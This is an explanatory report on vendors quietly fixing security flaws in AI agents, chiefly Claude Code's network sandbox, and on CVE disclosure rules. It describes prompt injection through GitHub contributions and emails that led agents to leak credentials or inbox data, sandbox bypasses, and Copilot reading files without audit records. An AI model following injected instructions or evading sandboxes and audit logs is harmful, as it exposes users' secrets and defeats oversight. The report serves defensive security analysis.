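# Silent patching of AI agent flaws and its effect on risk assessment

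## How AI agents are built, fixed and updated

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read files and browse the web as well as answer questions. Like other software, agents have security flaws, which vendors fix in updates. Vendors sometimes also publish an advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. They sometimes make a silent fix instead, repairing the flaw without telling users it existed.

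When a vendor repairs a flaw in an agent and says nothing, people can lose information they need. Those without the update still have the flaw, and those with it may want to know whether someone used the flaw against them before the update arrived. How much anyone loses depends on which part of the agent the vendor repaired and where that part runs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient running example because Anthropic documents its parts in some detail.

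### The parts of an agent

In Claude Code, the model gathers context, takes an action and checks the result, repeating this loop until it has finished the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the layer that supplies the model's tools and manages what it sees the harness. *How coding agents work*, by the independent developer Simon Willison, likewise defines a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model. The harness is ordinary software, made up of prompts, tools, permission checks, a sandbox and an update mechanism. Following a fix, however, requires distinguishing the system prompt and third-party libraries from the rest of the harness, and the safety classifiers from the main model.

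Only Anthropic can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and customers can usually see when it does. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each full model name identifies one fixed snapshot, and an updated version ships under a new name. Customers who use a short alias have less certainty. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that aliases move over time and differ by provider, so "opus" currently means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Even when customers use the full name, the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next piece of text) can all change while the name and weights stay the same, so customers may notice an effect without seeing the change that caused it. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour from a stable model that an update to this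 infrastructure is the most likely cause.

The system prompt is the text that the harness sends ahead of the conversation on every request, with instructions on using tools, behaving safely and formatting replies. Anthropic writes the prompt for Claude Code, and a customer can add to it or replace it, though replacing it removes Anthropic's safety instructions. Anthropic says it publishes the system prompt for its chat service, claude.ai, but it does not publish Claude Code's. Parts of Claude Code's prompt are visible while the program runs. Mikhail (2025), in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, used these to compare two major versions and found that the prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169 and the tool descriptions from 869 to 851. Such a comparison can miss changes. Breunig (2026), in *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, points out that software generally assembles system prompts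 from parts, many of them conditional, so two users of the same version may receive different instructions. A customer who notices a new sentence must also guess whether Anthropic added it to fix a flaw or to improve the formatting.

Safety classifiers are separate models that check what the main model reads or does. One threat they address is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic describes two layers of checks. A probe on its servers scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A second classifier then judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* notes that, from version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start by default in "auto mode", in which the second classifier reviews most actions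 in place of the user.

Customers can see some of Anthropic's changes to the classifiers but not others. The action classifier follows built-in rules written in plain prose, which customers can print, extend or replace. Anyone can therefore print the rules from two versions and compare them. A customer who extends the rules inherits Anthropic's later changes to them, while one who replaces them does not. But Anthropic is also moving the review of actions onto its own servers, and it can switch auto mode off from there, in which case new sessions go back to asking the user. A status screen shows whether the server is reviewing actions, but not what Anthropic has changed on the server.

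The rest of the harness is the program on the customer's machine. It includes the permission checks, which determine what the agent may do without asking, and the sandbox, which Anthropic defines as operating-system-level isolation of files and network. Customers can tighten the settings, but only Anthropic can repair the code. Claude Code is not open source, and the installer delivers a compiled program. An outsider can still compare the program before and after an update to learn what Anthropic repaired, but this technique, known as patch diffing, takes skill and time that most customers do not have.

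The harness also contains components that other people wrote. Claude Code searches files with ripgrep, an independent open-source tool, and normally comes with its own copy. On Alpine Linux, Anthropic instead has customers install ripgrep from the system's package collection. If ripgrep had a flaw, an Alpine user could install the repaired version directly, while most other users would have to wait for Anthropic to include it in a release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had done so unless a release note mentioned it.

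Claude Code is a component of other products. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the company's developer kit includes a copy of the Claude Code program. Anthropic has also released its sandboxing component as open source for other companies' agents. People who use those products may be running Anthropic's code without knowing which version they have, or that they have it at all.

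### The usual path of a fix

When the process works as intended, a flaw is reported and repaired, the fix is released, and an advisory is published. The flaw is then listed in a public catalogue, scanners alert users to it, and users install the fix. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such cases, describes much the same sequence in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which it adapted from an international standard. Governments also encourage this process. In July 2026 the US National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands released guidance on how to run a disclosure programme (NSA, 2026).

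Vulnerability reports are normally private. In *How we approach security*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in Claude Code to report it through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, and to allow time for a fix before going public. The vendor checks that the report is correct, ranks it against other work, then develops and tests a fix. Some secrecy is normal at this stage, and the question of silent patching arises only once the fix is released.

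GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes how projects with a public repository on the code-hosting service can handle a security flaw. The maintainers draft an advisory in private, work on the repair in a private copy of the code, and publish the advisory once the patch is available. They can also request a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose number scanners and security teams use to track the flaw. GitHub is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of the organisations that may assign these numbers within a stated scope, and it usually reviews a request within 72 hours. Requesting a number does not make the advisory public. After publication, GitHub reviews the advisory, adds it to its own database and may send an automatic alert to projects that depend on the affected software, which can take up to another 72 hours. If the maintainers left out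 the version that contains the repair, the alert still goes out, but without a safe version to move to.

Large organisations mostly learn of flaws through a longer chain. The CVE feeds the US National Vulnerability Database, which feeds the scanning tools that list what needs updating for the people who run the software. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that when a vendor skips the CVE, the databases, the scanners and the people who would have installed the patch can all miss it. The scanner is still working correctly, because it looks for known entries and this flaw has none. Researchers sometimes fill part of the gap. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, some publish their own technical advisory on the day the patch comes out.

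### Getting the fix to the user

An installed agent runs on the customer's machines and must be updated there, manually or automatically, while a hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers and changes for everyone at once. Claude Code comes in both forms. Anthropic runs its standard cloud sessions in virtual machines that it manages, while a terminal session uses the program on the user's own computer.

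An installed copy of Claude Code still depends on hosted parts, because it sends its requests to a model on remote servers and may rely on a classifier there. A company can leave the program on its laptops unchanged for six months and still receive changes to the hosted parts on the day the vendor makes them.

For the installed program, Anthropic offers several arrangements, and they determine how fast a repair arrives:

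- With the standard installer, updates download in the background and take effect the next time the user starts the program. A session left open keeps running the old code.
- The default "latest" channel delivers each release as soon as it comes out. The "stable" channel delivers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions.
- Copies that came through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager do not update themselves by default.
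- An administrator can switch updates off, or set a highest permitted version.

A pinned version is one that a customer has deliberately kept from updating. Customers have good reasons to pin. For example, an organisation may distribute the program through its own channels, or keep it on shared storage, where an automatic update on one machine can delete the file that sessions on other machines are using.

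A user's update lag is the time between the release of a fix and the moment the user installs it. The exposure window is the whole period during which the user runs a flawed version, and it may have opened long before anyone found the flaw. A hosted agent has almost no update lag, but it can have a long exposure window. A notice can shorten the lag only where there is something to install. It cannot shorten the part of the window that has already passed, but it can prompt people to review what the agent did in that time.

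Anthropic also lets administrators do the opposite of pinning by setting a minimum version below which Claude Code will not start. This is a good way to take a flawed release out of use, provided the administrator knows which release was flawed.

### Levels of notice

Between an advisory and complete silence there are several intermediate practices, and the differences are large enough that each needs a name.

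| Level of notice | What is public | How a customer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing public | No code and no note | By noticing a change in behaviour |
| Code change only | New code, or a new program file to compare with the old one | By patch diffing |
| Unmarked release note | A description of the change that does not mention security | By reading the note and guessing |
| Security release note | A statement that the change concerns security, without an advisory | By reading the note |
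| Component CVE | A CVE for a library or other part, but none for the product | From a scanner, if it can tell that the product contains the part |
| Full advisory | The flaw, affected versions, severity and remedy, normally with a CVE | From the advisory or a scanner alert |

People loosely call a fix "silent" when it comes with anything less than a full advisory. CERT/CC uses the term only when a vendor knows of a vulnerability, fixes it and doesn't mention that it existed, so a fix with even a brief security release note is not silent. The looser usage is understandable because a company that relies on scanners will miss a fix whether or not the release note marks it as a security fix. But it groups vendors who told nobody with vendors who told only people who read release notes, and the two call for different remedies.

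Release notes that don't label security fixes are the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists changes to Claude Code by version, and the entry for version 2.1.114, of April 18, 2026, records a fix for a crash in the dialog that asks for permission to use a tool. The bug was most likely just a crash, but a permission dialog is a safety control, and a reader has only that one line to judge whether the fix mattered for security. The previous version had come out a day earlier, and by the time Anthropic's documentation mentioned version 2.1.302, a customer screening every release by hand would have had nearly 190 more version numbers to check.

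A component CVE can also mislead, because it describes the library accurately but a security team may reasonably take the absence of an entry for the agent to mean that the agent is safe. When a code change is the only sign of a fix, the people best placed to learn of the flaw are those patient enough to reverse-engineer the program, who may not be customers. Hosted parts often can't be examined this way because outsiders have no copy of the code.

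Customers, researchers and regulators all need notice of fixes, but for different decisions. Customers must decide whether to install an update now, and a company that has pinned a version would have to interrupt its own testing schedule to do so, based on what the vendor has said. Researchers who test agents must decide whether a result from one version still holds for the version people are using. If an attack that worked in March fails in May, the vendor may have repaired the flaw, or the model may have responded differently that day, and it is difficult to know which without a record of the change. Regulators must decide whether to rely on a vendor's own account of its risks or demand more, and a list of known flaws that omits the quietly repaired ones will make that account look better than it should.

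## Documented cases of quietly fixed agent flaws

Outsiders usually learn of a quiet fix when a researcher reports a flaw, then discovers that the vendor has fixed it but finds no notice. Flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox are the best-documented examples because part of its code is public and both Anthropic and the researcher have given dates.

### Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox

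Claude Code's network sandbox restricts which servers the agent's commands can contact. The user lists the permitted domains, and a proxy on the user's machine should block all others. This protection matters most after a successful prompt injection, when the agent may be running an attacker's code. The sandbox should still prevent that code from sending passwords or source files to the attacker. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on October 20, 2025. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in the sandbox, and the security researcher Aonan Guan says both have existed since that release.

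The empty-list flaw affected users who permitted no domains, expecting to cut the agent off from the network. The sandbox instead let it connect to any server. A GitHub user called bendrucker raised the problem on November 18, and Guan reported it through HackerOne on November 21. Anthropic fixed the underlying library, sandbox-runtime, on November 24 and released the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 two days later. The CVE entry came out on December 4, according to OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025).

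Press accounts disagree about who found this flaw. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), in The Register, credits Guan with finding and reporting both flaws, while SecurityWeek credits a different researcher. Anthropic thanks bendrucker in the library's advisory, which GitLab reproduces in *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. The dates mostly reconcile these accounts, since bendrucker raised the flaw first and Guan, who says he found it independently, reported it three days later.

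Anthropic repaired the flaw quickly but told Claude Code's users very little. The release note for version 2.0.55 mentioned a change to how the proxy looked up domain names but did not mention security. The CVE covered only the library, which most users have never heard of. When Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code itself, Anthropic declined because "the root cause is in the library". On the levels of notice, this case combines a component CVE with an unmarked release note. Nothing prompted companies that had relied on the setting for those five weeks to check what had left their machines.

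The CVE entry also gives the flaw a score of only 1.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker would need high privileges and gain little. Guan thinks the score is too low, with good reason. The assumption may suit the library on its own, but Claude Code reads text written by strangers, and a successful prompt injection can let an attacker use the agent's own access. A security team that sorts alerts by severity would probably have left this one near the bottom, even if its scanner had detected the library.

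The hostname flaw lasted much longer. The sandbox's filter and the operating system could read the same server name differently, so sandboxed code could reach a server the user had not permitted. The flaw affected people who had used a wildcard to permit every address under a domain. Anthropic fixed it in the library's public code on March 27, 2026, and says it shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan reported the flaw on April 3, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding. He published his research on May 20. He counted roughly 130 affected releases over about five and a half months, according to Penligent, which makes security-testing tools. Notices from public bodies, such as OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*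 (2026), appeared within a day of his post.

Anthropic told The Register that it had found the flaw before Guan's report and that "anyone can view" the fix. Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic gave users no advisory, CVE or changelog note about a flaw in a safety control they had configured themselves. He said vendors can reasonably differ over CVEs but that "the advisory is a must".

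Guan also argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people without one know they are unprotected. This is too strong as a general claim, since even with the hostname flaw the sandbox blocked ordinary connections to servers the user had not permitted. But he is right about users who let the agent run where it could reach their credentials because they trusted the sandbox, and an advisory would have helped those users most.

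Penligent reports that Anthropic described the bypass in the message attached to the public code change, so anyone following the library's development could have learned of it. Anthropic's original release note for Claude Code 2.1.88 listed about 40 changes, including the removal of a stray space after pasted images, but omitted the sandbox repair. For most customers, the only sign of the fix was a code change in a component they did not know they had. In July 2026, GitLab still listed only one advisory for the library, which covered the empty-list flaw.

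#### Which version contained the repair

Anthropic says that version 2.1.88 fixed the hostname flaw, while Guan says that every version through 2.1.89 was vulnerable and that 2.1.90 was the first safe one. Version 2.1.88 is hard to check because Anthropic withdrew it. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake*, the company had accidentally included a file that exposed the program's readable source code. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) found that the download was no longer available from npm, a public registry of software packages, by April 5. The current changelog has no entry for 2.1.88, and its entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 do not mention the repair.

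The date of the public code change doesn't settle the matter, because a fix can be in the code before it is in a release. Rapoport (2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*. OpenAI merged one security fix the day it released version 0.138.0, but the fix first reached users in 0.139.0. The best way to resolve the Claude Code dispute would be to run version 2.1.89, which Guan counts as flawed but which should be safe if Anthropic is right.

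Customers can avoid the dispute by treating 2.1.90 as the minimum, since both sides accept that it contains the repair. Only about two days separated 2.1.88 from 2.1.90, and the slower release channel caused a longer delay. On April 5, npm's "stable" label still pointed to version 2.1.85, which predates both. Customers who had chosen that channel for its reliability therefore still had the flaw nine days after Anthropic had made the repair and a description of the bypass public.

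### Claude Code flaws with full advisories

Anthropic has published full advisories for other flaws in the same sandbox:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), published on February 6, describes a way for code in the sandbox to arrange for commands to run outside it the next time Claude Code starts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), published on April 21, concerns a flaw that let sandboxed code and Claude Code between them write files outside the user's project. It carries the maximum severity score of 10, and version 2.1.64 contains the fix.
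- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), published on July 24, concerns a flaw through which a malicious project could run code outside the sandbox. It affected versions from 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163.

The two GitLab entries give customers information they lacked for the hostname flaw, including the affected versions, the first safe version, what an attacker would need, and advice to update for people who do so manually. A scanner can also match the entries to Claude Code by name. stack.watch lists another CVE for a way around the dialog that asks whether the user trusts a project, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions three CVEs in Anthropic's connector for Git, the version-control system.

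But these advisories came well after the repairs. Version 2.1.84 was out by March 26, so the fix in 2.1.64 had been available for at least 26 days before its advisory on April 21. Version 2.1.162 came out on June 3, so 2.1.163 probably followed within days, more than a month before its advisory. Anyone who checked in between might have called these fixes silent, so some fixes that appear silent are disclosed later. This delay does not explain the hostname flaw, which still had no advisory when Guan published, almost eight weeks after the public code change.

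Anthropic may be more likely to publish an advisory when an outsider reports the flaw. In both GitLab entries, the company thanks a researcher who reported through HackerOne, but it says it found the hostname flaw itself. An outside researcher expects credit and may publish anyway, so a vendor has some reason to write the advisory. This is a guess from a few cases, and Guan's other findings don't fit it.

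### Prompt injection in GitHub tools

Software teams can have an AI agent automatically review proposed changes or answer bug reports on GitHub. Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, tested three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text that strangers could write, such as the title of a proposed change. Instructions hidden in that text could lead an agent to expose the keys and access tokens available to it.

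Guan reported the problem to Anthropic in October 2025. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November the company raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It also revised the security section of the tool's documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report about Copilot as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but a copy of Guan's post held by ThreatCluster gives it as $1,337. The findings became public on April 15, 2026, when *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

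These may not have been fixes in the same sense as the sandbox repairs. The Next Web warns that people on older versions may never learn that they are exposed, but it does not name a version in which any of the companies repaired the flaw. It adds that defences against prompt injection are only partial, because language models cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. If no version is fully safe, updating is not enough. Users needed a warning against running these agents on strangers' contributions while the agents had access to valuable credentials.

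A documentation change can include that warning, but it mainly reaches people who read the documentation afterward. Teams that had already set up the tool had little reason to reread it. The Next Web suggests that vendors hold back partly because the industry has no established way to disclose prompt injection, which comes from the model's behaviour rather than a particular line of code. This may explain why the vendors did not assign a CVE, but it is a weak reason for not publishing an advisory, since an advisory can recommend a safer configuration as easily as a new version. The three companies evidently considered the reports serious enough to pay for, but there is little evidence of harm. The Next Web says attackers are already exploiting such flaws, but its account of these three agents describes only the researchers' own demonstrations.

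### Security fixes in public release notes

Vendors describe many other fixes in their public release notes. In *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, Pik (2026) reviewed every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and found more than thirty security-relevant fixes. Yossi Pik co-founded Backslash Security, which sells a product for tracking which versions of AI agents a company runs. His team reproduced several of the flaws on older versions, and he knows of no public evidence that attackers used any of them.

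Some flaws concerned individual permissions. Users who allowed Claude Code to search for files also unknowingly allowed it to run other programs and delete files. A rule against reading certain files did not apply to the agent's search tools, which could still return those files' contents. A safeguard against deleting the user's home folder failed in some cases, and Anthropic had to repair its deletion safeguards twice in the period.

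Other flaws affected controls that companies set for all their staff. Companies can list the outside tools that Claude Code may connect to, but one badly formed entry caused the program to discard the whole list without a warning. Helper agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, could ignore the list. An administrator could therefore have written a sensible policy and deployed it correctly but still had no protection, and nothing in the settings would have revealed this.

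One of Pik's own examples contradicts his claim that people running the current version have nothing to worry about. Before version 2.1.153, Claude Code could send a user's Anthropic login token to their company's gateway, a server that many organisations use to monitor the agent's traffic. If the gateway recorded the tokens, they stayed in its logs after the update. Pik advises affected companies to check those logs and replace the tokens, but a customer who updated automatically and never read the release note would not know to do either.

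The release notes vary in how clearly they identify security fixes. In the entry for version 2.1.113, Anthropic begins three lines with "Security" but uses an ordinary "Fixed" line for a flaw that let commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user. That line appears between fixes for messages missing from a transcript and the wording of a confirmation message. A customer who searched the log for "security" would have missed it. In the entry for version 2.1.101, by contrast, Anthropic mentions "a command injection vulnerability". Most of Pik's examples thus fall somewhere between an unmarked release note and a security release note.

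CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* says that Anthropic did not publicise these fixes. This is fair if it means that the company did not draw attention to them, but Pik says that all of them were in the public changelog and that Anthropic documents "more than anyone". Anthropic also publishes Claude Code advisories on GitHub, including one for CVE-2026-39861 during the period he reviewed, so he overstates his case when he says that there is no advisory feed and that the changelog line is the only notice. His complaint holds for the fixes that get no advisory.

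Some of Pik's colleagues objected that every software company finds flaws and patches them. He told CyberScoop that the pace makes agents different. Anthropic released about 30 versions of Claude Code in May, and one April release contained eleven security fixes. At that rate, companies that test each version before deploying it can quickly fall behind. The objection is still reasonable, because a diligent vendor would also produce a long list of fixes. Pik accepts this, and warns that vendors with fewer public fixes may be disclosing less.

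Backslash's review of Codex shows a similar practice at OpenAI. Rapoport read the notes for 14 stable releases between April 30 and June 18, 2026, and listed a dozen security-relevant changes, none of which had a CVE. One fixed a command for viewing changes to a project, which could run code chosen by whoever had written the project. Another fixed a flaw that could let a company's security check report a result as blocked while the agent's script went on using it.

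Codex is open source, and its release notes link to the developers' explanations of each change, which are more informative than a line in Claude Code's changelog. For the command that could run a stranger's code, OpenAI's developers cited an internal security ticket, so the company knew it was fixing a security flaw. But customers had to follow the links to learn this. Because Codex does not update itself, a clear notice is also more important than it is for a program that does.

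### Quiet fixes to hosted agents

Customers of hosted agents have nothing to install and usually no code to compare. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's files for its employees, and Microsoft's audit log should record each file it uses. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual record. He reported this to Microsoft on July 4. Microsoft gave August 17 as the completion date for its fix, and Korman published his account on August 19. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same problem a year earlier.

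Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". It told Korman that it would not issue a CVE, because the fix would reach customers automatically, and that it did not plan to notify them. Customers had reason to know about the flaw even if they did not have to install anything. Companies use audit logs to investigate leaks and to prove who has seen confidential files, and the fix could not restore the missing entries. An investigator who did not know about the flaw might take an empty log as evidence that nobody had used Copilot to read a file.

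A vendor can issue a public notice for a flaw even when it fixes the flaw on its own servers. Microsoft did this in June 2025, when it issued a CVE for EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Copilot.

Researchers at the security company Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send information from a user's inbox to an outsider, a flaw known as ShadowLeak. The agent sent the information from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have seen it leave through the company's own network. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and found in early August that the attack no longer worked. OpenAI acknowledged the report and marked it as resolved on September 3. Users had no public sign of the flaw or its repair until Radware published its findings on September 18.

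Radware later found a related attack that got around the repair. It reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in December. Outsiders could test whether the first repair was sufficient only because Radware already knew what to look for.

### How the cases were selected

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Made public | Notice from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, empty-list flaw | November 18 and 21, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | CVE on December 4, 2025 | Component CVE and unmarked release note |
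| Claude Code, hostname flaw | April 3, 2026, after Anthropic had found it | March 31 or April 1, 2026 | May 20, 2026 | Code change only |
| Claude Code Security Review, prompt injection | October 2025 | No fixed version named | April 15, 2026 | Change to the documentation |
| Claude Code, fixes in Pik's review | Found by Anthropic, according to Pik | April to June 2026 | With each release | Release notes, some marked as security |
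| Microsoft 365 Copilot, audit log | July 4, 2025 | August 2025 | August 19, 2025 | Nothing public |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 18, 2025 | Nothing public |

These cases cannot show how often vendors fix flaws quietly. Researchers and reporters picked most of them because the vendor had said little, and a flaw with an ordinary advisory rarely makes the news. This selection makes quiet fixes look more common than they are. However, the table cannot include fixes that no outsider noticed, which biases it in the other direction.

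The table is also a poor guide to which vendor is most secretive. Four of the six rows are about Anthropic, but three of those come from Guan's research, and the fourth is there because Anthropic publishes a log detailed enough for Pik to study.

Calculating a rate would require the total number of security flaws each vendor had fixed, and only the vendors have that figure. It cannot be counted from release notes, because the hostname repair does not appear in any of them.

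## When a fix gets a public identifier

Most of the quiet fixes described so far had no CVE when they became public. Some of the vendors explained why, and the rules of the CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, support some explanations better than others.

### How a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program relies on CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign most identifiers. It had 23 CNAs in 2016 and 502 by the end of March 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Many are vendors that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Others are research firms, national response teams or bug-bounty platforms. Organisations called Roots oversee groups of CNAs, and a Board has the final say.

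The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, separate what a CNA must do from what it should do. This distinction gives vendors much of their freedom.

A finder who wants a CVE identifier first asks the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor. The CVE programme calls this the CNA's right of first refusal. Since August, a CNA loses this right unless it offers a way to request an identifier without agreeing to terms that would obstruct a CVE record. This could matter for agents because vendors receive many reports through bounty platforms that have their own terms.

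The CNA then decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is broad enough to include most of the agent flaws in the previous section. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign a number anyway.

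If the CNA accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, it should assign an identifier when the flaw is public or soon will be. It should disclose the flaw if it could do significant harm, or if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. These are recommendations, whereas a CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw it expects to stay secret. A vendor that finds a flaw itself, fixes it and tells nobody therefore breaks no binding rule.

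Once a CNA has made a number public, it must publish the record within 72 hours. The record must include at least one product, the type of flaw, a description and a link to a public source. The rules recommend, but don't require, that the record name the first safe version, which is the information most customers need.

The finder's options after a refusal depend on whether the flaw is already public:

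| Is the flaw public? | The CNA's response | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours | A Root decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, has another CNA assign a number within 72 hours |
| No | It decides that there is no vulnerability | The finder can open a dispute |
| No | It accepts the vulnerability but will not number it | A requester that is also a CNA can assign the number if its scope allows, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so |

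Publishing a flaw is the finder's best way to get it an identifier. Under these rules, Guan's May 20 post about the hostname flaw would have let him appeal to a Root if the vendor's CNA had refused to assign one, although someone would still have had to request it.

Anyone can dispute a decision, a missing number or the content of a record. If the parties can't agree, the record may carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and some disputes never end. A CNA can also reject a record it has published, for example if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, but it must explain why.

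### Flaws in a shared library

Anthropic refused to give Claude Code its own CVE for the empty-list flaw, saying the fault lay in its sandbox library. This was consistent with the CVE rules. A CNA must not assign more than one CVE when several products share the same vulnerable code, and updating a library to fix a flaw does not count as a new vulnerability in the product. Claude Code would have needed its own CVE only if the library had been sound and Anthropic had used it incorrectly.

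There is a good case for this because a popular library can be part of thousands of products, and a separate identifier for each would overwhelm security teams with duplicates. Some of those products will never run the faulty part of the library.

But a single CVE entry can cover both a library and a product that uses it. The CVE Program's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) lists both Claude Code and the developer kit, with the last affected version of each. The security firm VulnCheck, which is a CNA, published that entry in April 2026 for a suspected flaw. The entry for the empty-list flaw could also have listed Claude Code beside the library. The rules also recommend that a product's advisory cite the library's CVE, but Anthropic published no such advisory. The rule against duplicates therefore explains why Claude Code had no separate CVE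 number, but not why the information about it was missing.

The problem is harder when one company writes the library and another writes the agent. From April to July 2026, the CVE Program ran a pilot that let vendors add a statement to another organisation's CVE record, saying whether a library's flaw affected their own product. Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens were taking part as of May. The CVE Program hoped mainly to spare customers false alarms, but a vendor could also use the statement to admit that its agent was affected. Participation was voluntary and open only to vendors that were CNAs. Anthropic became a CNA in the last days of the pilot. The CVE Program planned to review the results in August before deciding whether to continue.

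### Flaws in hosted agents

CVE entries are most useful to people who have an update to install, so an entry for a hosted agent can look like extra work for no benefit. Microsoft gave essentially this reason when it refused to issue a CVE for the gap in Copilot's audit log.

The rules don't support that reason very well. A CNA must not refuse a number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. This principle dates from at least the 2024 rules, which Board members discussed on the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. The rules also recommend, but don't require, disclosure when customers need to assess their risk, even if they have nothing to install. The CVE Program records no change to that recommendation since May 2025, so it already applied when Microsoft made its decision that summer. Microsoft ignored it, although companies that used the log to investigate leaks plainly had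 a risk to assess.

A record for a hosted service can use dates in place of version numbers. With an entry giving the start and end dates of the audit log problem, investigators would have known which months of records they could not trust. The programme also has a tag for flaws that affect only hosted services, so teams looking only for updates to install can filter them out, which addresses much of the complaint about clutter. The tag suits mixed agents less well, because a flaw in a classifier on Anthropic's servers can affect people who run an installed program.

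In September 2026, the CVE Board discussed a similar problem with records that bundle several flaws under one number. Participants noted that information about the fix may not be enough when customers also have to investigate, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Customers of hosted agents are often in this position.

### Behaviour that the vendor intended

On April 6, 2026 VulnCheck published three CVEs for Claude Code. All three had high severity scores, and all three are now rejected.

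CVE-2026-35021 concerned a way to run commands through Claude Code's prompt editor. VulnCheck gave it a severity score of 8.4. The next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that a demonstration existed and that the technical impact would be "total". By April 13 the record carried the "disputed" tag. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) records that VulnCheck rejected it on May 29 because normal use of Claude Code could not trigger the affected code. By then, customers had faced a serious-looking entry for more than seven weeks.

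VulnCheck rejected CVE-2026-35022 for a different reason. The behaviour was real, but Anthropic had documented it in Claude Code's help text, which warns users to run the non-interactive mode only in directories they trust. VulnCheck therefore concluded that the behaviour was intended, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) says the last of the three required an attacker who already controlled the program's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to it). VulnCheck considered that level of access equivalent to already being able to run code.

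The rejections look reasonable. The current rules advise CNAs not to treat well-documented choices by an authorised user as vulnerabilities, and using non-interactive mode is such a choice. Without this limit, almost any powerful feature could get a CVE, since an agent that runs commands can do damage whenever someone points it at the wrong files. False entries can also confuse readers even after they are rejected. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the security company Tenable both still show a "high" severity beside the word "rejected", so a busy reader could either take the entry for a serious flaw or dismiss it.

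Even so, the rejection of CVE-2026-35022 made a useful warning harder to find. Teams that run Claude Code automatically on strangers' contributions need the warning about trusted directories, and a scanner could have shown them the original entry. The rejected entry no longer lists any affected versions and gives the warning only in its explanation, which few people will read.

VulnCheck, not Anthropic, withdrew the entries, and its reasons remain public. Outsiders can therefore dispute them, which they can't do when a vendor makes the same judgement about a private report and closes it.

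### Flaws in how a model responds

A CVE record marks products or versions as affected or unaffected, but susceptibility to prompt injection is usually a matter of degree. Suppose one model follows a hidden instruction in one attempt out of fifty, and its successor in one out of two hundred. The newer model is better, but both are affected, so the vendor can't truthfully call either version safe.

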